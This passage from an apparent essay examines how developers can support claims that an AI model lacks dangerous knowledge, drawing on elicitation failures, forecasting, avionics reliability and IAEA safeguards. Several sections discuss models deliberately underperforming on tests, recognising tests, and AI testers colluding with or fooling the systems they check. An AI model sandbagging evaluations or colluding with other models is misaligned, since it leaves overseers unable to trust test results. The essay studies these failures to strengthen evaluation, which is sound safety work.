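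*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found many more errors of this kind in older tests. It audited 230 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, including 98 where the grader had rejected the answer. The audit attributed 86 of these rejections to errors in the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model. Excluding the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. On another benchmark, 30 of 50 questions about condensed matter had errors, and correcting them raised the model's score from 61% to 87%.

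If the answer key is wrong, testers will record a failure every time the model gives the right answer, however many times it does so. This problem affected at least 37% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A grader who overlooks right answers at random does less damage. If the grader misses half of them, the probability of detection on each attempt falls by half, and testers can make up for this with more attempts.

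Using a wrong key for training is worse still, because it penalises the right answer and rewards the specialist's mistake.

Chandra and colleagues found the errors because they examined the failures. Testers who hope to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill have less reason to examine failures, since failure is the result they want. An easy precaution would be to recheck the answer key whenever two strong models from different companies give the same answer and it differs from the key.

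The physicists could settle these disputes because the problems used known techniques, which let them follow a correct solution once they looked for one. If a model used methods that no specialist understood, perhaps nobody could tell whether the model or the answer key was wrong.

Astra's remaining failures are hard to interpret too. The one problem it failed with web search required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution relies on stretching the terms of the question. No other model solved it. Without web search, Astra failed three more problems and wrongly rejected two of them as impossible.

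### Safety margins and forecasts

Elicitation doesn't have to be perfect if the developer leaves a safety margin. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could do 60% of a set of tasks, and testers get it to do 20%. The model is still below the dangerous level as long as the testers elicited more than a third of what it can do. It is hard to know how large the margin should be. A developer who allowed for a threefold error on CyberSecEval 2 would have expected a score of at most 15%, but the score with the next scaffold was 71%.

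Such a margin also doesn't help when the score is zero, because three times zero is zero. Testers could instead measure how far the model is from success by giving it easier tasks. If it can't plan a routine laboratory procedure, it is presumably a long way from cultivating a dangerous pathogen. Barnett and Thiergart object that this assumes the easier ability appears far enough ahead of the harder one for evaluators to notice. A single advance in training or elicitation might produce both at once. Like other extrapolation from easier tasks, the method also works better for skills than for isolated facts.

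Some people who build evaluations think they can make probabilistic forecasts of the results of future elicitation, even though they can't guarantee that no future method will elicit a capability. They would record the money, staff time and computation they used for elicitation, and predict what ten or a hundred times as much would achieve. For example, they might estimate what a determined group could get out of the model four years from now with $1 million. If the top of the forecast's 95% range crossed an agreed level, the developer would treat the model as having the capability. Comparing old forecasts with later results would show how wide the range should be, and a lack of any trend in the results would itself be a reason for caution.

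If forecasters have a published record, it seems too harsh to say, as sceptics do, that their forecast may be little more than experts agreeing on a hunch. But the record will overstate their accuracy when the system is more capable than its testers. A forecast that a model can't do something is shown to be wrong only if somebody later gets the model to do it, so a wrong forecast counts as correct if nobody ever elicits the ability.

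Forecasts are useful for deciding whether to release a model, because that decision can depend on a small probability. They don't support the claim that K is absent, unless it would be acceptable for K to be present but very hard to elicit.

### What a falling apple can reveal

A developer who can't rely on testing might argue instead that the system has seen too little information to know K. The strength of that argument depends on how much a very capable system could infer from very little, a question people have debated since long before language models.

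Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a story in which people with an average IQ of 140 represent an AI, and the beings who send them messages represent us. One day the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second, and they stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks. More messages follow every ten years. People work out that the messages are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space, then discover the physics of that space and eventually the psychology of the senders. The senders suspect nothing, because half a billion years for the people is three days for them.

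In his short story "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The story makes such a mind easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that one could do this, because Yudkowsky decided what the characters would discover.

The computational physicist titotal (2023) replied to the claim at length in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, accepting that the first few frames would be very informative. Two pictures of a turning apple might reveal that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and a third might suggest acceleration. After that, each frame adds less, and the 21st shows almost nothing new.

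The evidence for gravity as Newton described it, with every mass attracting every other, isn't in the frames. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move just over a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds, and the slightest wind would hide it. (The reply's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) The webcam would show both apples falling side by side at the same rate. That fits Newton's law only if there is an enormous mass out of sight, and a camera on an accelerating spaceship would record the same motion. General relativity would be even harder to infer. One of the main reasons for preferring it to Newton's theory was a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

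titotal illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity.

Part of this dispute is about what the original claim means. Yudkowsky wrote that the superintelligence would be considering relativity as a hypothesis, while the reply is about whether it would have good reason to believe it. In the comments, one reader argued that relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind familiar with curved geometry, so it could be among the hypotheses from the start. Another pointed out that the system would also have to infer that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, which takes far more information than inferring the laws of physics.

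The reply seems right that three frames can't establish relativity. But this shouldn't reassure developers much, because real systems learn from far more data. According to 张, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a fairer test in February 2026: train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. By 1911, astronomers had known about the problem with Mercury's orbit for decades.

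### Limits of information and limits of computation

Two different limits are involved here, and only one of them is a sound basis for a restriction claim.

The first is a limit of information, which *That Alien Message* states in two parts. One new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and it can't reveal anything about a quantity unrelated to it. The first part hardly constrains a system with a camera. Three frames of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, come to about 22 million bits before compression. By comparison, one commenter on the reply cites an estimate by Yudkowsky that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits to write down.

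The second part matters much more. As the reply notes, an excellent camera also produces a large file in a dark room with its lens cap on. Or suppose the engineering system has to guess a building's seven-digit door code, which a machine chose at random, and nothing the system has ever seen depends on that code. Its first guess has a one in 10 million chance of being right, and making the system a thousand times more capable wouldn't change that. The argument from training data rests on this inequality, which applies to every system.

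The more capable a system is, the harder it is to show that the data are unrelated to K. An auditor who passes a file as irrelevant relies on the connections they can see. A more capable system might find others, for example by combining design files with safety drills to learn about people.

The second limit is computation. Even when the data determine the answer, finding it may take more work than anyone can do. For example, physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a crystal of salt. But writing down the exact state of just 28 electrons, on a grid with ten points in each direction, would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

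The online puzzle *Challenge* shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Its author wrote a short program using only whole-number arithmetic, simple logic and lists, published its output file, and asked readers to find a short program that would generate it. Readers had quickly solved an earlier puzzle in which each number depended in a simple way on two others. The author expected nobody to solve this one, although anyone who guessed the right program could confirm it by running it for about ten minutes.

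Computational limits are a poor basis for a restriction claim because they usually depend on the best known method, and a more capable system may find a better one. The system may also not need an exact answer. Physicists learn useful things about salt from approximations, and the engineering system can predict which button an operator will press without simulating the operator's brain.

Limits on a system's information are firmer, but they last only while its access to the world stays the same. No video of falling apples shows the attraction between two small masses, but Henry Cavendish measured it in the eighteenth century with a 160-kilogram ball and a very sensitive balance. A system that can order an experiment, or persuade a person to do one, isn't limited to what it has already seen. A developer who relies on the system lacking information therefore has to state what it can measure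 and request, as well as what it was trained on.

### Using AI systems as testers

Other AI systems may be able to test a system that people can't test properly. Clymer outlines one arrangement for reinforcement learning, where a model may avoid trying the strategies that would reveal its ability. One assistant model, trained to imitate what people would suggest after long thought, proposes strategies for the tested model to try. Another checks whether the tested model carried them out competently. If the performance is suspiciously poor, a person writes better actions for the tested model to learn from.

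This would save a lot of work, but testing would still be limited by human ability. The suggestions imitate human ones, so a strategy that no person would think of goes untried, and the last step needs a person who can do better than the model did.

A tester as capable as the system might overcome that limit. Before relying on the tester's null results, the developer would need to know how often it finds knowledge that the system has. Tests on planted abilities can't establish this for the hardest cases, because a tester that finds every planted human-level skill might still miss all the superhuman ones.

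The developer would also need to know whether the tester has the same gaps as the system. Models trained on similar text tend to fail on the same questions, so the most convenient tester, another copy of the same model, is probably the worst choice.

Finally, a tester that is itself a model might underperform on purpose or cooperate with the system it is meant to test. Checking for this takes another test, and a model that can fool the first test may be able to fool the second. Developers might try to avoid the problem with a chain of testers, in which people check a slightly stronger tester and each tester then checks a stronger one. But if each step has a 95% chance of being sound and the steps are independent, a chain of ten has about a 60% chance of being sound throughout.

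These concerns matter much less when an AI tester finds something. If it reports a prompt that makes the engineering system describe how operators behave under stress, a person can run the prompt and compare the description with real records, without trusting the tester or understanding how it found the prompt. Developers can therefore use AI testers to refute a restriction claim long before they know enough to use them to support one. They could have several models from different companies search for a refutation, and check everything the models report.

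## How much evidence a claim of absence needs

Even if the most capable tester finds nothing, there is still some chance that the model has the knowledge. Anyone who relies on a restriction claim has to decide how large a chance they can accept, based on what they would lose if the claim were false.

### Working backwards from the cost of a mistake

Suppose a company gains G by acting on a restriction claim that is true, and loses C by acting on one that is false. Let q be the probability, after all the testing, that the model has K. Acting on the claim pays on average only if the expected gain, (1 − q)G, is larger than the expected loss, qC. In other words,

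q / (1 − q) < G / C

If being wrong costs 1,000 times what being right gains, q must be below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

Failed tests often can't bring q down that far. If a method has a chance b of being blind to K, then no number of failures can push the odds that the model has K below b times the starting odds. With a starting probability of π, the company can't reach its target unless

b < (G / C) × (1 − π) / π

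The table gives the largest b that the company could accept, even with unlimited testing:

| Cost of being wrong, relative to the gain | Highest acceptable q | Largest b if π = 5% | Largest b if π = 50% | Largest b if π = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | no limit | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 times | 0.001% | 0.019% | 0.001% | 0.00001% |

Repeated sampling had a blind spot of roughly 20% on obscure facts in small models. That is too large everywhere except the top left corner, where the starting probability is already low enough without any tests.

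Running more tests of the same kind does not change the blind spot, b. Testers could try to measure b by planting facts, but they would have to find 2,995 in a row to show that it is below 0.1%, and the planted facts would have to be at least as hard to find as real ones. Good training records look more promising, because if they justify a starting probability of 5% instead of 99% that the model has the knowledge, the acceptable b grows by a factor of about 1,900.

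This calculation is too strict for misuse, because misusers may also fail to elicit what the testers missed. If they have a one in ten chance of succeeding, the average harm from a wrong claim falls to a tenth, and the acceptable b rises tenfold. This adjustment doesn't apply to the transit planner that Kumar and Garrabrant imagined, because the planner could use a model of its reviewers even if nobody could elicit it.

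People will disagree about C, often by a lot, but a rough figure is enough to show that a set of tests falls short by a factor of 200.

### Software that may fail once in a billion flights

Aircraft engineers ran into a similar problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A program that just meets this limit fails about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers running one copy should expect to wait 1.1 million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they should still expect to wait 114 years for a single failure, which is very little data.

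Littlewood and Strigini concluded in the same year that, for someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only about an even chance of running another thousand without failing. Similarly, if every success rate for an elicitation method is equally likely beforehand, 300 failed attempts give only about an even chance that the next 300 will all fail.

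Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate fell as engineers fixed earlier bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. A developer who keeps testing a model and training away whatever the tests reveal is relying on a similar trend.

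The other shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program, so that if one version makes a mistake, another can still give the right result. This works if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish independence by experiment at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it aren't strong enough to treat it as an axiom.

That objection matters for anyone who hopes to shrink a blind spot by combining elicitation methods. If five methods each had an independent 20% chance of being blind, all five would be blind only 0.03% of the time, which is within the 0.1% limit. But suppose there is a 1% chance that something defeats every method, such as a model that recognises any kind of test. The combined blind spot is then at least 1%, ten times the limit, however many methods the testers add.

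Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives one input a month but that engineers can test ten times a second. Such a system would need only 16 days of testing. A claim about what a rarely used product will do is therefore far easier to support than a claim about what the model inside it contains.

Aviation regulators deal with the problem by asking for evidence about how engineers made the software. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers of the most critical programs must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and show that their tests exercised every decision in that code. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, whose parameters don't correspond to written requirements.

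### Undeclared nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to make claims of absence about whole countries. Its governing board decided in 1995 that inspections should give "credible assurance" that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, according to IAEA training slides. Inspectors can count the fuel rods a government has declared, but they can't visit every building where it might have hidden something.

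The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* says that before the agency reaches a conclusion about a country, it must have done enough verification work, evaluated all the relevant information it has about the country, and dealt with every anomaly and inconsistency it found. The information includes the government's own accounts, the designs of its facilities and inspection results. A country can also sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

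The conclusion the agency may then draw depends on how much access it had. If a country has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the agency has finished all its evaluations and found nothing, it can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Without the protocol, it can conclude only that *declared* material did. For countries with no agreement in force, it draws no conclusion.

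The agency does not give the stronger conclusion automatically. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 137 countries had both agreements in force, but only 75 of them received it. The agency was still evaluating whether another 61 had undeclared activities. It drew no conclusion at all for 15 countries whose agreements used an outdated text that limits what it can check.

Ukraine is the most useful example for AI testers. In a June 2026 statement, the EU said the agency had found no signs of a proliferation concern there in 2025. The agency still did not draw the stronger conclusion, because the war kept it from verifying some of the declared material. In the same situation, many AI developers would have reported a clean result.

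Even this system can take a long time to discover what a government has hidden. The IAEA eventually concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had tried to sanitise the sites. Inspectors also have an advantage over AI testers because they can weigh uranium and look for the traces it leaves, whereas a model can contain a fact about a pathogen without being any larger.

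### Arguing that a model can't

AI developers increasingly make safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A safety case often includes an inability argument, which holds that the system couldn't cause a given harm even if nobody tried to stop it.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, examine the assumptions behind such arguments. They write about scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developer didn't intend, but the assumptions also apply to restriction claims. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant capability. They must have tests for all of them, or good reason to think that a model that fails the existing tests would also fail the missing ones. The tests must be realistic enough to predict what happens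 in use. The elicitation must bring out nearly everything the model can do, or the evaluators must know how to extrapolate to the rest.

A developer could try to meet part of the last condition by arguing that the model is incapable of underperforming on purpose. Balesni and colleagues point out that this argument is circular if the test measures an ability that deliberate underperformance requires. They also suggest testing a series of models at regular steps in general ability. If scores on dangerous tasks rise across the series and then level off or fall in a stronger model, that model may be underperforming deliberately.

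A footnote in the same paper describes a much better kind of argument for inability. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can't process audio, and anyone who knows its architecture and training data can see this without running a test. It accepts only text tokens, so it can't take a sound recording as input. This argument covers every possible recording, including those no tester would think to try.

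According to the footnote, this kind of argument gets harder to make as systems become more autonomous, because a system may acquire the means it lacks. An agent built around a text-only model could install a speech recognition program and read the transcript. The original claim about the model would still be true, but people could no longer rely on it to keep a conversation private.

### What companies publish

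For most dangerous subjects, companies cannot use a model's architecture to show that it lacks the knowledge, so they rely on tests. Google DeepMind acknowledged in April 2025 that the right amount of elicitation is an open question.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* mainly criticizes companies' reports on models from 2025 for not explaining how their results lead to their conclusions. OpenAI placed its o3 model below its high-risk threshold for biology, even though the model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests it reported, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturated. OpenAI didn't say what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that doesn't show Sonnet 4 is safe, because Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities.

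The critique also found signs of poor elicitation. On some AI research tasks, Anthropic scored one model at 0.21 and its successor at 0.24, while the evaluation group METR had scored the older one at 0.51. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable. Even so, the gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. When Google DeepMind recalculated the result of its only test of AI research to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72.

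AI Lab Watch also discusses the hacking benchmark on which a better scaffold raised the score from 5% to 100%. Meta's tests had supposedly ruled out dangerous hacking abilities, and the model turned out not to have them. Meta's conclusion was right, but its reasoning was wrong and would have led to the same conclusion about a dangerous model. A developer's past claims can therefore all be true even if its method is unreliable.

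Practice has since become more explicit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of 15 July, breaks its argument about misalignment into numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations listed near the end include the possibilities that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

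Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less weight to safeguards or to training in good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

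That last admission makes the agreement weak evidence, because the method would probably lead to a finding of low risk in both cases. An argument from limited capability also goes out of date quickly. By the time Jurkovic and colleagues published their review in October, Anthropic had released newer models.

Whether a model has crossed a threshold is also a separate question from whether it is dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

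Outside reviewers may see more evidence than they can publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers can't redo the reasoning, so they have to trust METR's judgment, which is better than trusting only the company.

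Company frameworks don't settle how much evidence is enough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds and provides for regular risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the third version for abandoning the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. The European Union's code sets how hard developers must try, by requiring at least state-of-the-art elicitation, but a developer could comply fully and still have a 20% blind spot.

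### Evidence and wording for each claim

The IAEA words its conclusions according to how much access it had, and this practice would also work well for AI. The table applies it to the five claims of absence. The wording is invented, and each sentence reports both the result and the evidence behind it.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Wording it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model does not state K when asked | A random sample of real questions, put to the whole product with its filters in place | "The product never stated K in 3,000 questions sampled from customers in November. At 95% confidence, it does so in at most 0.1% of such questions." |
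| 2. No reasonable prompt yields K | Varied prompts, with and without thinking; large token budgets; several scaffolds; a detection rate measured on planted knowledge | "Our red team spent 500 hours and did not elicit K. The same procedure found 57 of 60 planted facts." |
| 3. Modest training does not yield K | Fine-tuning that leaves K out, demonstrations from the forbidden domain itself, and a control model that never had the knowledge | "Fine-tuning on up to 1,000 related examples, none containing K, raised accuracy no more than it did in the control model." |
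| 4. The parameters do not encode K | Records of every stage of training, a measured miss rate for the filter, and tests aimed at likely leaks | "We found no K in the training data. Our filter caught 99% of the marked documents we planted, and tests for leaks found none." |
| 5. The model cannot work K out | A list of everything the system can read, measure or request, and an argument that none of it depends on K | "The system has no network access, and we know of nothing among its inputs that bears on K." |

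Probes are missing from the fourth row because one that finds nothing adds little support.

The strongest claim, in the last row, has the weakest wording because the developer can list the system's inputs but not everything a capable system might infer from them. If the system designs things for people to use, some of its inputs certainly relate to people, so the developer shouldn't make claim 5 about psychology in any form.

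### From evidence to a defensible sentence

Suppose the developer of the invented engineering system retrains it without the keypad specifications and the drill records, and wants to announce that it has no usable model of human psychology. The developer must first define "usable", and decides that a system with a usable model, when shown two control panels that meet the same technical standards, picks at least 60% of the time the one that operators misuse less.

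The training records help less than the developer hoped. The filter caught 995 of the 1,000 marked psychology papers that the developer had planted, but the remaining manuals were written for human readers about machines that humans use. A starting probability much below 50% would be hard to defend, and the developer cannot justify claim 4.

The testers then ask 300 direct questions about attention and memory, and the system answers none of them. But a system that has never read any psychology might understand operators without understanding the questions. Fine-tuning the system on some published reaction times helps it with others no more than it helps a control model. This is decent evidence that the system lacks isolated facts, but little evidence that it lacks general understanding.

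The panels are a better test. The system picks the less misused panel in 104 of 200 pairs, or 52%, when guessing would get 50%. A system with a true rate of 60% would score this low only about 1% of the time. A matching system trained on unfiltered data picks the correct one in 160 pairs, so the test detects the ability in a system that has it.

Finally, a second team trains copies of the system to have 30 skills that draw on knowledge of people, and doesn't tell the testers which skills. The testers find 27. If b is 10%, the probability that the system has a usable model can't fall below 9%. But three misses in 30 are compatible with a true miss rate of 24%, which would raise that minimum to 19%.

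So the evidence is strong enough for decisions where a mistake would do a few times more harm than a correct decision would do good, perhaps up to ten times. A customer could use it to decide whether to pay an ergonomist to review the system's designs, since the worst outcome is an unnecessary fee. The evidence is far too weak for the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind.

The developer should drop the announcement and write something like this:

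"In December 2026, our test team showed version 4 of the system 200 pairs of control panels, with no records of human behaviour to consult. It chose the panel that operators misuse less in 52% of the pairs. Guessing would get 50%, and a matching system trained on unfiltered data got 80%."

A second sentence should give the figure of 27 out of 30, and a third should state that the result expires in June 2027, or sooner if anyone retrains the system or connects it to records of what people do. The shorter statement "We found no evidence that the system models people" would also be true, but it would be true even if nobody had looked for any.

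### Whether this standard would forbid every deployment

This standard doesn't forbid every deployment, because most don't depend on a claim that some dangerous knowledge is absent. It does rule out those that do, since no published test of a language model has shown a blind spot below 0.1%. A company that sells a system for designing control panels, for example, doesn't need the system to be ignorant of people, and would probably prefer that it knew about them.

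If a deployment depends on a claim that the model lacks certain knowledge, the developer can narrow the claim by giving it an expiry date. This limits how long a mistake can do damage and gives someone a reason to test again when new scaffolds or training methods appear. The IAEA similarly draws new conclusions each year. The developer can also name the testers and their resources, so that readers know which attackers the result covers.

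A fallback changes the calculation most, because it lowers C. Suppose the developer hosts the model, monitors its use and can withdraw it within an hour. If this cuts the harm from a wrong claim from 1,000 times the gain to ten times, then starting from even odds, the largest acceptable blind spot rises from 0.1% to 10%. That limit is still demanding, but testers could hope to show they meet it by planting 29 facts and missing none.

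Balesni and colleagues split the risk from scheming into three factors: the chance that a system can scheme, the chance that it will if it can, and the chance that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. If each is 10%, the product is 0.1%, so the safety case doesn't have to rest on the claim of inability alone. A fallback reduces the third factor. However, they warn that any such numbers would very likely be miscalibrated today, and that arguments about whether a system *will* scheme are too immature to be a core part of the case.

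All of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model. A claim about an open-weight model must hold indefinitely, because downloaded copies will still exist when better elicitation methods arrive. If such a model might know how to cultivate a dangerous pathogen, and the training records can't show that this is very unlikely, the standard does forbid release. The calculation already includes, as G, whatever the developer hoped to gain by publishing the parameters.
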